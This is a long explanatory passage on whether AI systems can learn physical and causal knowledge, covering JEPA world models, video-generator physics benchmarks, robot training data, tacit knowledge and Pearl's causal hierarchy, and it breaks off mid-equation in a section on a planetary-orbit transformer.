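LeCun thinks we can't teach a system about the world by treating video like text and training the system to predict the next frame. His example, as Dina reports it, is a camera that pans across a room. Nobody could work out every detail of the part still out of view, and a system trained to do so will produce a blurry average.

The blur comes from averaging over possible outcomes. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and the training penalises the squared error of each pixel. The prediction with the lowest average penalty shows a half-transparent ball in both places, an outcome that never happens. Text is easier because a model can give each possible next word its own probability. LeCun therefore wants researchers to abandon generative methods for understanding the physical world, though he accepts that they work for language.

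He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part and leaves out the pixels. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes its three components, and they work together as follows:

1. An encoder *E* turns the visible part of a video, *x*, into a compact list of numbers called a representation.
2. A second encoder, *E′*, does the same for the hidden or later part, *y*.
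3. A predictor *P* guesses the second representation from the first. It may also receive extra information *a*, such as a robot's next movement.
4. Training adjusts the system to reduce the difference between the guess and the target. A common version of the loss, the number that training reduces, is

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖₁,

which adds up the absolute differences between the two lists.

The encoder can leave out whatever nobody could predict, such as the flicker of leaves, and keep the position of the car in front of them. But if both encoders left out everything and gave the same list for every video, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), researchers prevent this collapse either by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first or by adding a term to the loss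 that keeps the representations varied.

LeCun's case against predicting pixels is weaker than it used to be. Most current video generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into one possible continuation, so they can show the ball going left in one video and right in the next. Many JEPA models make only a single prediction. They can ignore the leaves, but if it matters which way the ball rolls, they face the averaging problem again, this time in their representations. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts probabilities to address this.

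### From video to robot arms

Meta tested the idea at scale with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that the model's encoder has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of internet video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could control a Franka robot arm that had supplied none of its data, without training on the particular task. *World Models* (2026), another survey, reports that V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% on a test of recognising movements, but only 39.7% on a test of predicting what people in kitchen videos would do next, even with five guesses each time.

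The published robot results for its successor are much more detailed. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept an improved V-JEPA encoder fixed and trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. To give the robot a task, they show it a picture of the finished result. The system generates many possible sequences of movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and picks the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to that of the picture.

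The table shows how often a real arm succeeded. The two π models are robot controllers that take written instructions.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

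Zholus and colleagues warn against reading this as a contest, since the systems had different training and received their goals in different forms. The π models may have failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their robot data. The larger RoboJEPA model did better than the smaller one on all three tasks, which a young child would find easy, but it still failed to move an object to a new place almost three times out of four.

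The most useful result for judging limits concerns how the prediction error falls with computing power *C*. It follows the curve

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where *E* is a floor that more computing power cannot get below, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. With the original training, the largest models were already close to the floor. This could look like a principled limit of learning from video. But when the researchers trained the models to predict further ahead in the last phase, the floor itself dropped. It depended at least partly on the method of training.

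Skills also appeared in a sensible order as computing power grew. In simulation, the models, which received no touch signals, first learned to control the arm, then to carry an object, then to get around an obstacle. Only those trained with about 10²² operations could push an object towards a target.

### Do video generators follow physical laws?

Video generators offer a second way to check what systems can learn from watching. When OpenAI introduced its generator Sora in 2024, it described such models as "world simulators". *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) takes a similar view of Google's Veo 3, and describes the model's video of a basketball bouncing downstairs as respecting gravity and conserving momentum. But a convincing video is weak evidence. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generator may show an apple falling only because the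 written prompt said that it falls.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated videos of simple shapes moving and colliding, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models did very well on cases similar to the training videos but failed on others, such as those with speeds outside the training range. They seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a general law. This counts against the idea that a generator will discover physical laws simply by learning to predict familiar videos accurately. But the training videos showed only a tiny artificial world, so the result is limited evidence about systems trained on millions of varied videos.

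*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) uses real experiments instead. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, consists of films of 66 set-ups involving falling objects, fluids, heat, light and magnets. A model is given the start of a film and has to generate the next five seconds, which a program compares with what really happened. Each set-up was filmed twice, and the difference between the two takes shows how close a match anyone could reasonably expect. The paper found that how realistic a model's videos looked had little to do with how accurate their physics was.

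In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found faults in the test itself. Of its 198 videos, 69 had unclear prompts. One prompt described a ball rolling towards a rubber duck but did not give the ball's speed, so neither a person nor a model could have predicted whether it would reach the duck. In 59 videos, the scoring picked up movements unrelated to the experiment.

After they corrected these faults and revised the scoring, the ranking of the six generators they tested changed considerably. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Clearer prompts raised most models' scores, so some apparent failures of physics had been caused by unclear instructions. Removing the stray movements lowered every model's score, which showed that some apparent successes had been artifacts of the scoring.

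*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) is a newer test that doesn't need a matching film. It sets 40 tasks, measures quantities such as positions and angles in the generated videos, and checks whether these obey the relevant physical law. Across eight generators, videos could be consistent from one frame to the next and still score poorly on physics, and results varied widely between tasks.

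These results give some support to LeCun's view that a system can learn to produce realistic pixels without learning reliable physics. But they don't show that his alternative learns better physics, because the generators were tested on producing accurate videos and RoboJEPA on moving a robot arm. We also can't tell from these scores whether more data or different training would fix the errors.

### Why adding images has helped so little

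Most chatbots that accept images are built more simply than either of these. Developers attach an image encoder to a finished language model and continue training on pictures paired with text. If pictures supply what text leaves out, these vision-language models should know more about the physical world than the text-only models they started from.

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) tested this on 30 models, using only written questions so that both kinds of model could be included. One test had 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big", and checked whether a model's internal representation of a word was closer to its synonym than to its opposite. The other had 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a sight, sound, texture, taste or smell, such as whether frying or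 steaming fish is louder.

On the multiple-choice test, the researchers compared four vision-language models with the text-only models they were built on. Training on images raised scores by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, or 2.32 on average. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, slightly above the human 88%, although it had none of those senses. On questions about vision, the one sense it did have, it scored only 60%, while humans scored 85%. This is probably because many of the visual questions also tested spatial reasoning. For instance, they asked which way the opening of a 7 faces after you turn it 45 degrees. Someone who has seen many sevens but can't turn one in their head will get this wrong.

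Yang and colleagues blame the training data, because a still picture with a caption shows what an object looks like but seldom what happens when someone folds or turns it. Their results suggest that the way developers combine images with text matters too. CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions together from the start, had the highest score on visual words in the first test, at 75%, compared with 70% for BERT, a text-only model from 2018. But CLIP did worse than BERT on words for the other senses, and the two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

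Xie and Alanwar's experiments provide better evidence. They gave six vision-language models pictures and text that contradicted each other. A sensible observer relies more on whichever source is more reliable at the time. The models adjusted in the right direction, but only 11 to 82% as much as they should have, and many answers copied the text. In a related experiment, a robot controller never learned to use a visual marker that identified the task in every training image, because the written instruction already specified the task. Training changes a model only where it makes errors, so if the text is enough to get the answer right, training does little to make the model learn from the picture, however much information the picture contains.

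Extra training without any new pictures also closed part of the gap. After GPT-4o-mini was trained on some of the written questions, its score on the others rose from 58% to 79%. But it remained far behind people on the spatial questions, and the same training did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models. Both explanations are probably partly right, and both describe engineering gaps. Most of the models Yang and colleagues tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current systems would do.

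### Giving a language model shapes instead of pictures

If the difficulty is partly spatial rather than visual, pictures may be an inefficient remedy. In their November 2026 proposal, *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski point out that people who cannot form mental images still do well at mentally rotating objects, and that blind people develop a good sense of space. They therefore gave a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, direct access to shapes and positions.

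Each object enters the model as a set of numbers alongside the words. Five of them give its position, rotation and size, and another 32 describe its outline. When the model reads "move the coin to the right", it updates the coin's numbers in a separate store called the workspace. Before the model answers a question about the scene, a filter hides the earlier text, so the model has to rely on the workspace.

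The model answered 71% of 300 new problems correctly, compared with 38% when the researchers replaced the contents of the workspace with zeros. It was nearly perfect on questions about position, but got only 55% right on questions about gaps and contact between outlines. It could also draw roughly correct outlines for many objects missing from its shape training, such as an umbrella and a croissant. This fits the earlier evidence that language models already have a good deal of knowledge about appearance that they do not normally use.

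The drop from 71% to 38% is less impressive than it sounds. Once the filter has hidden the text, the model can find the answer only in the workspace, so emptying it was bound to lower the score. Magnan and Kozlowski don't report how an ordinary language model scores on the same problems, so we can't tell whether the workspace is better than words. The system also handles only flat shapes built from about 50 basic outlines. The changes to the model made it somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

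The workspace also would not determine which side "left" refers to. The model learns that moving left lowers one of the numbers, but the scenes come from a simulator, and people in the mirror-image world could have produced exactly the same numbers. The system would need a camera or some other sensor to connect the numbers to an actual room.

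## Can skills and know-how that nobody writes down become training data?

A camera can show an AI system what skilled work looks like, but not everything the workers know. In his February 2026 essay, Herrmann-Pillath gives four reasons for a principled limit on AI, and three of them depend on knowledge that is missing from existing data. Some of it isn't online, some consists of unpublished failures, and some is tacit. For each kind, we can ask whether someone could record it and what they would have to record.

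### Private facts and unpublished failures

Much of what isn't online is on file somewhere. Hospitals, companies and tax offices hold huge archives. Herrmann-Pillath, for example, used his legal surname in his employment long before he mentioned it on his blog. Privacy, secrecy and cost keep developers away from such archives, but a system that got access could learn from them. Facts that left no trace, such as what was said in an unrecorded conversation in 1931, are lost to people as well.

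Unpublished failures matter because a record of only successes can mislead. Suppose ten laboratories try a technique, nine fail, and the tenth publishes. Readers see one success in one attempt, although the true rate is 10%, and more papers selected in the same way won't correct the estimate. Herrmann-Pillath adds that researchers learn from the errors themselves, since each one shapes the next attempt. To capture what they learn, a laboratory would have to save every attempt with its settings and result, and preferably the researcher's reason for each change.

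Robot developers already turn some unwritten know-how into training data. *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) describes a robot model with one component that learns which movement produced which change in the scene. That component can train on failed attempts, because a robot that knocks over a cup still records how its movement affected the cup.

### Polanyi's cyclist

Tacit knowledge is harder to collect because the people who have it can't simply write it down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea well known, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Someone hammering a nail concentrates on the nail and is aware of the handle against her palm only in the background. If she concentrates on her palm instead, she will probably miss. Polanyi thought that all knowledge, even in mathematics, depends on this kind of background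 awareness, because people have to understand an explicit rule before they can apply it.

His best-known example is cycling. A rider who starts to fall steers towards the side she is falling to, and Polanyi worked out how sharply she has to turn:

curvature of the path ∝ angle of imbalance / speed².

A cyclist going twice as fast needs to steer a curve only a quarter as sharp to correct the same imbalance. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. But sensors on a bicycle could record its angle, speed and steering, and a program could learn the relation from the recordings. So even when nobody can put a skill into words, instruments may be able to measure traces of it.

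Herrmann-Pillath doesn't consider this possibility when he says that no dataset contains a guitarist's implicit knowledge because that knowledge is tacit. He is more convincing about video, since a film of a master class doesn't show how hard each finger presses and may miss what a student picks up from a teacher's example. To record these, someone would have to put sensors on the strings and fingers, then record many lessons, including each correction and what the student did next. This would be laborious but doesn't look impossible. The recordings still wouldn't contain what playing feels like, though a robot may not need that to play well.

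### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), argues that people have used one word for three different things.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because it is secret, because they assume everyone knows it, or because they don't realise it matters. In the 1970s, Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser and found none that had succeeded using published articles alone, without contact with someone who had a working laser. Some builders had kept a certain wire short without knowing that its length was important. Herrmann-Pillath's example of chip-making, where a few firms hold much of the knowledge, probably involves mostly this kind of tacit knowledge.

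Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as keeping a bicycle upright. Collins sees no barrier in principle to giving it to machines. People can't balance a bicycle by following Polanyi's rule because they can't calculate fast enough, but they could if the bicycle fell over slowly enough.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. Cycling in traffic, for example, takes more than balance, because cyclists and drivers follow local habits about who gives way, which differ between cities and change over time. Collins holds that people learn these habits only by taking part in the society that has them, and that nobody knows how to build a machine that can do so. This is the strongest form of Herrmann-Pillath's third reason, and he touches on it when he mentions the coordination that group cooperation requires.

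Language models have made Collins's position harder to defend. People follow many unstated conventions when they write, such as how to refuse an invitation politely, and a model can learn these from examples. But a model doesn't automatically pick up conventions that change after its training, and many local habits never appear in writing.

### Expert talk without practice

Collins also has a theory that seems to favour language models. He and Robert Evans argue that a person who spends long enough talking with specialists can learn to judge questions in their field as they do, without ever practising it. They call this interactional expertise.

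Collins tested the claim on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades but had never done their work. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine researchers compared the answers. Seven of the nine couldn't tell who was who, and two took Collins for the physicist. In related experiments, colour-blind people could pass as having normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch could not pass as having it. Collins thinks this is because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, whereas few people do with perfect pitch.

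If people can acquire judgement through immersion in talk alone, a model trained on vast amounts of expert writing might acquire some too. Collins has resisted this conclusion because he thinks people become fluent by belonging to a community, not by processing its texts.

Others doubt the claim even for people. Collins used the example of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind, had never used her hands, and had learned a great deal from books that people read to her. The philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Madeleine still had a body with a front, a back and an inside, which may have helped her understand what she heard. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima argue in *The value of practice* (2016) that nobody has shown that talk alone is enough, and that what people understand depends on how they were immersed in a practice. Collins had spent years visiting laboratories,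 so his own case doesn't show how much he learned from talk and how much from what he saw there, and seven written questions are a narrow test of judgement.

### Can written advice teach laboratory skill?

Interactional expertise doesn't include the ability to do the work. Collins could discuss gravitational-wave detectors but couldn't build one. This leaves open whether advice from a system that has read about a practice can help a beginner carry it out.

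*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with little or no laboratory experience do laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 participants worked alone through tasks that model how biologists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading language models of the time. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all the core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

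The trial tested whether advice from mid-2025 models, mostly in text, gives beginners practical laboratory skills. It did not measure the models' own knowledge, and a current model might give better advice.

The trial also can't rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with the models to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with the models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

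Tacit knowledge alone doesn't explain the detailed results. Growing cells requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group and 69% of the language-model group succeeded. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, partly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, even though this information can be written down. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that demonstrations may convey bench skills better than text does. If so, recordings of skilled people at work would be more useful than additional written instructions.

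### How developers record skill for robots

In remote operation, a person controls a robot's arms while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The recording fits the robot exactly, but someone may have to repeat a ten-second movement hundreds of times. The operator usually can't feel what the robot touches, and often can do little more with its hand than open and close it.

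First-person video is much cheaper. People wear cameras while they cook, repair or pack things, and software estimates where their hands are. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, assembled 50,000 hours of such video, after starting with about 104,000 and discarding footage in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped, or little happened. They describe each hand at each moment with eight numbers: three for its position, four for its orientation, and one for how far it is open. Where the tracking includes the fingers, they calculate openness *g* from the distance *d* between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

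g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed),

and keep the result between 0 and 1. Since a simple robot gripper also has a position, an orientation and an opening, the robot can learn from the same numbers. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a related method that converts human hand movements into movements for 15 kinds of robot. It helped to produce a training set of about 38,100 hours without any privately collected data.

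Eight numbers are enough to describe how someone puts a cup on a shelf, but they leave out nearly everything that matters about a guitarist's left hand, including how each finger moves and with how much force.

Simulation can produce training data without recording people. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that it works well for robots that fly or walk but is unreliable for handling objects. Friction and contact depend on tiny surface details, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

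### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data reported when he wrote covered about one year, and many robots and operators had collected it in under a year. At that rate,

100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years.

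The calculation assumes that the rate of collection never rises and that robots need as much data as chatbots. If the total doubled every year instead, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, and he doesn't offer the 100,000-year figure as a forecast. He recommends using conventional engineering to put robots to work, so that they collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded that stands to gain from this advice, says its machines gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages.

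Human video has already changed the scale of training data. Ma and colleagues mention a system, Dyna-2, trained on a million hours (about 114 years) of first-person video. Goldberg had doubts about learning from video because software can't recover precise hand movements from it, and he didn't expect anyone to solve this in the foreseeable future. Estimates of hand movements are still imprecise, but the results below suggest they are useful.

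*HumanScale* (2026) found that a robot model's error in predicting movements fell steadily as the amount of human video, *D*, rose from 100 to 5,000 hours. The error followed

L = a − b ln D,

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Every doubling of *D* therefore reduces the error by the same amount, b ln 2, so the step from 2,500 to 5,000 hours helps only as much as the step from 100 to 200. More data keeps helping, but each improvement costs twice as much as the last.

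### Touch

More video may not help if it lacks something essential, and the roboticist Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that it lacks touch. Brooks has built humanoid robots since the 1990s and now sells warehouse robots on wheels, so he too has a commercial interest in this question.

He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had found good ways to capture and store them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch, and we have no established technology to record, transmit and replay it. Yet the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.

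Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. She does light the match, though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with normal touch. The films suggest that touch makes people far faster and surer, but they don't show that dexterity is impossible without it.

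Brooks himself treats missing touch data as an engineering gap. He describes an MIT device in which a person's gloved hand moves a robot hand mounted beside it while sensors in the robot's fingers record contact. Ma and colleagues also cite a system, Being-H0.8, that learns from touch as well as video. These recordings are crude compared with what the 17,000 receptors in a human hand sense, but they show that researchers can turn some touch into data.

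### What the robots of 2026 can do

The most informative tests use tasks or surroundings the robot hasn't trained for. The results below come from real robots with no extra training on the individual tasks.

| Model | Training data | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-HumanWAM | 14,600 hours from robots | 20 tasks | 20.0% |
| Open-HumanWAM | The same, plus 45,900 hours of human video | The same 20 tasks | 30.5% |
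| GE-Act 2.0 | 300 hours | 100 tasks with new scenes and objects | 17.1% |
| GE-Act 2.0 | 30,000 hours | The same 100 tasks | 44.1% |

Both models improved with more data, but both still failed more often than they succeeded. A hundred times more data raised the success rate of *GE-Act 2.0* by 27 percentage points, or 13.5 for each tenfold increase. If that rate continued, 90% success would require about 75 million hours of data, or 8,600 years. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, but they suggest that making a robot reliable by collecting more of the same data would take an enormous amount of it. The model also did best at the skills its data covered most, as we would expect if missing data caused many of the failures.

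A little practice on the task itself helps far more. *Motus2* (2026) compared versions of a model on five tasks, including screwing in a light bulb, after each version had trained on the robot it would control. The model never succeeded without first-person human video. With the video, it succeeded 51% of the time on average, and an additional stage of robot training raised this to 84%. In Ma and colleagues' tests with changed lighting and tablecloths, adding human video before the robot training raised the success rate from 2.5% to 67.5%. Video of human hands evidently conveys something about skill that a robot with a different body can use.

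The most impressive figures come from companies describing their own products. In April 2026, Generalist, a robotics company, reported 99% success on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. Its model, GEN-1, had learned from half a million hours of recordings from devices people wore, followed by about one hour of robot data for each task. Without the human recordings, the success rate on the same tasks averaged 19%. The company chose which results to show, and says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

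Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its model can use unfamiliar kitchen appliances and fold laundry with a robot for which it had no folding data. According to The Decoder, it folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time, which the company says matches experienced human operators on their first try with that robot. BusinessGhana quotes a researcher who says that success with an air fryer rose from 5% to 95% after half an hour of improving the instructions. The low score partly reflected how people had asked, as with some of the language models tested on sensory knowledge. The evidence from homes is less precise. An earlier model, π0.5, could clean kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, but Physical Intelligence acknowledged that it didn't always succeed on the first attempt.

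Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) has the result most relevant to Herrmann-Pillath's guitar teacher. Generalist notes that showing someone how to press two Lego bricks together is much easier than describing it. The company therefore gave its model a single demonstration of each task, 3 to 12 seconds of sensor readings and movements, with no further training. The model succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks such as opening jars and zips. After brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. These are simple skills, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. But if the figures hold up, a machine can already learn some things from example that its teacher would struggle to explain.

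Collective knowledge is harder to supply in this way. Generalist trained some versions of GEN-1.5 only to put one block in a bowl, but they sometimes began sorting blocks by colour. Some owners might want this and others might not, depending on what the blocks were for. The company concedes that success varies with the task, the workplace and the user, and that a robot must also learn what not to do. A recording of someone's hands seldom shows what to avoid, although people in the workplace could correct the robot if it could learn from them.

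## Can a system learn causes from recordings, without acting?

A film of a skilled worker shows only what happened after the movements she made. Before a robot can choose its own movements, it also needs to know what would have happened if she had moved differently. Ma and Narayanan think a system can learn cause and effect only by acting and seeing what changes, though it could do this in software as well as in the physical world. Computer scientists have proved a narrower version of the claim that a system has to act to learn causes. Their proof depends on the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen.

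### Two lamps

Suppose a camera films two lamps, X and Y, which can change once a minute. A lamp counts as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The wiring follows one of two models:

- In model A, a fair coin decides whether X is on. Y copies X nine times in ten and does the opposite the rest of the time.
- In model B, a hidden device U tosses the coin and X always shows the result. Y copies U nine times in ten, and no wire connects X to Y.

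Both models produce the same film. The lamps are both on in 45% of minutes, both off in 45%, and different in 10%. Whenever X is on, the probability that Y is on too is

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9.

Now someone switches X on by hand. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = 1), to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. In model A, Y still copies X, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9. In model B, the switch has no effect on the hidden coin, and

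P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

More film won't show which model is right, because any given film is equally probable under both. But if we switched X on ten times and Y came on nine of those times, the odds in favour of model A would rise by a factor of (0.9/0.5)⁹ × (0.1/0.5), or about 40.

The film does rule out some answers. X is already on in 50 of every 100 minutes, and switching it on then changes nothing. Y is on in 45 of those 50 minutes and off in 5. Whatever Y would do in the other 50 minutes, the probability that it is on after someone switches X on must lie between 0.45 and 0.95. Timing rules out more. If Y always changes a second after X, Y can't be controlling X, but a hidden device could still be controlling both, switching Y a second after X.

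### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The lowest level is seeing, as when a doctor asks what a symptom reveals about a disease. The next is doing, as when a patient asks whether aspirin will cure a headache. The highest is imagining, as when a patient whose headache has gone wonders whether it would have gone without the aspirin.

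In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that information from one level is almost never enough to answer all the questions at the next. They describe the world as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from others and from unobserved background factors. They assume a finite number of variables and no causal loops. For every such set of mechanisms, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Such an alternative can be built by letting a single hidden variable determine all the observed ones, as in model B.

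The word "almost" is needed because the step from doing to imagining has exceptions, though a set of mechanisms drawn at random would have zero probability of being one. More data from the lower level or more computing power would not remove the limit, so it is principled. But it applies only to a learner that has observations alone and no knowledge of how they came about. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that nobody can infer causes from observations.

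Their invented medical example shows how badly observations can mislead. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and seldom to others. The drug helps resistant patients but kills the rest.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
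| Survival in the doctors' records | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone had the same treatment | 25% | 40% |

The drug looks good in the records because most of the people who took it were resistant.

Someone who knows how the doctors chose can still get the right answer from the records. If the choice depended on blood pressure and otherwise only on chance, they can work out survival among treated patients separately for those with and without high blood pressure, then weight the two results by each group's share of the population:

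1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25.

*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* shows exactly when such a calculation is possible. It doesn't require an experiment, but it does require knowing what influenced the doctors. A language model could learn that from a single sentence in a hospital guideline.

### Other people's experiments

A language model can learn something about interventions from text, because text often reports their results. Alaswad and colleagues overlook this when they argue that language models train on fixed collections of text and therefore learn correlations, P(Y | X), whereas intelligence requires P(Y | do(X)). Suppose a medical journal reports that doctors gave a drug to patients chosen at random and that 25% survived. Although the model is trained to predict these words as it would any others, they state the result of an intervention, and a model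 that learns what they state has learned something about P(Y | do(X)). Textbooks, repair manuals and recipes are full of such statements.

Even recordings of actions can mislead a system about causes, as the doctors' records did in the example. A system that watches drivers will find that braking goes together with pedestrians in the road, but the correlation alone doesn't show that the pedestrians cause the braking. A recorded action is as good as an experiment only if the person chose it at random or the learner knows why they chose it. The same applies to video models and to the world models favoured by Alaswad and colleagues, who concede that a world model trained only on passive data may also learn false causes.

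A learner can also pick up the method of experimenting from recordings. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) tested this with agents that learned by imitating an expert. The expert first tried out different variables to find which ones mattered, then used what it had found. The agents could act only during the test, when they discovered causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Verbal explanations helped, even when two features had always occurred together in training and the recordings alone could not show which one mattered. Language models could also follow such a strategy after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

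These results are compatible with the theorem, because the agents found the new causes by acting. During passive training, they had learned a routine, such as switching each lamp on in turn and watching the others. The paper cautions that its environments were simplified and that learning by acting can be much more effective. It also predicted that language models would develop more robust causal strategies with further training in settings where they could act. Developers now routinely train them this way, so purely passive language models are no longer typical.

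### What a capable agent must know

Two theorems concern what an agent must already know if it does well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In the lamp example, an agent might have to bet on whether Y is on after X gets stuck on. A ticket that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if Y is on is worth buying in model A but not in model B. An agent that bets well after every change of this kind must behave differently in the two models, so its behaviour reveals which one it is in.

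*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Here it means a model that estimates, to within a known error, the probability of each next state given any current state and action.

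The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see all of it, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities don't change over time. The agent always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. Its goals can be sequences of up to *n* steps, such as fetching a part, fitting it and then testing the machine. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can pose goals to the agent and watch what it does can then work out an estimate P̂ for every transition, with an error of at most

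|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times. It can aim for the door to open at most 30 times or more than 30 times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. If the questioner repeats the test with 31, 32 and so on, the number at which the robot switches goals is roughly the number of openings it acts as if it expects.

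If the door opens half the time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. But for a rare event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error could still be 0.0015 at 1,001 steps, which is more than the probability itself. A very capable agent could therefore have no knowledge of some rare dangers. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

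The researchers tested the method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but they could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from its behaviour. The agent had learned from a record of random actions. Because random choices cannot depend on a hidden cause, the record amounted to a long series of experiments, and the agent was able to acquire causal knowledge from it.

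The 2025 theorem requires less causal knowledge than the earlier one. If two things always change in the same step, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which causes the other, but it may need to know this when the environment itself changes. Richens and colleagues also note that they showed only that the agent's behaviour contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, as every real robot does. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses that case.

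### Planets without gravity

Neither theorem guarantees that a system trained only to predict recordings will acquire a world model, because it doesn't have to achieve any goals. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether prediction alone produces one. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

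They then gave the model a little extra training to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

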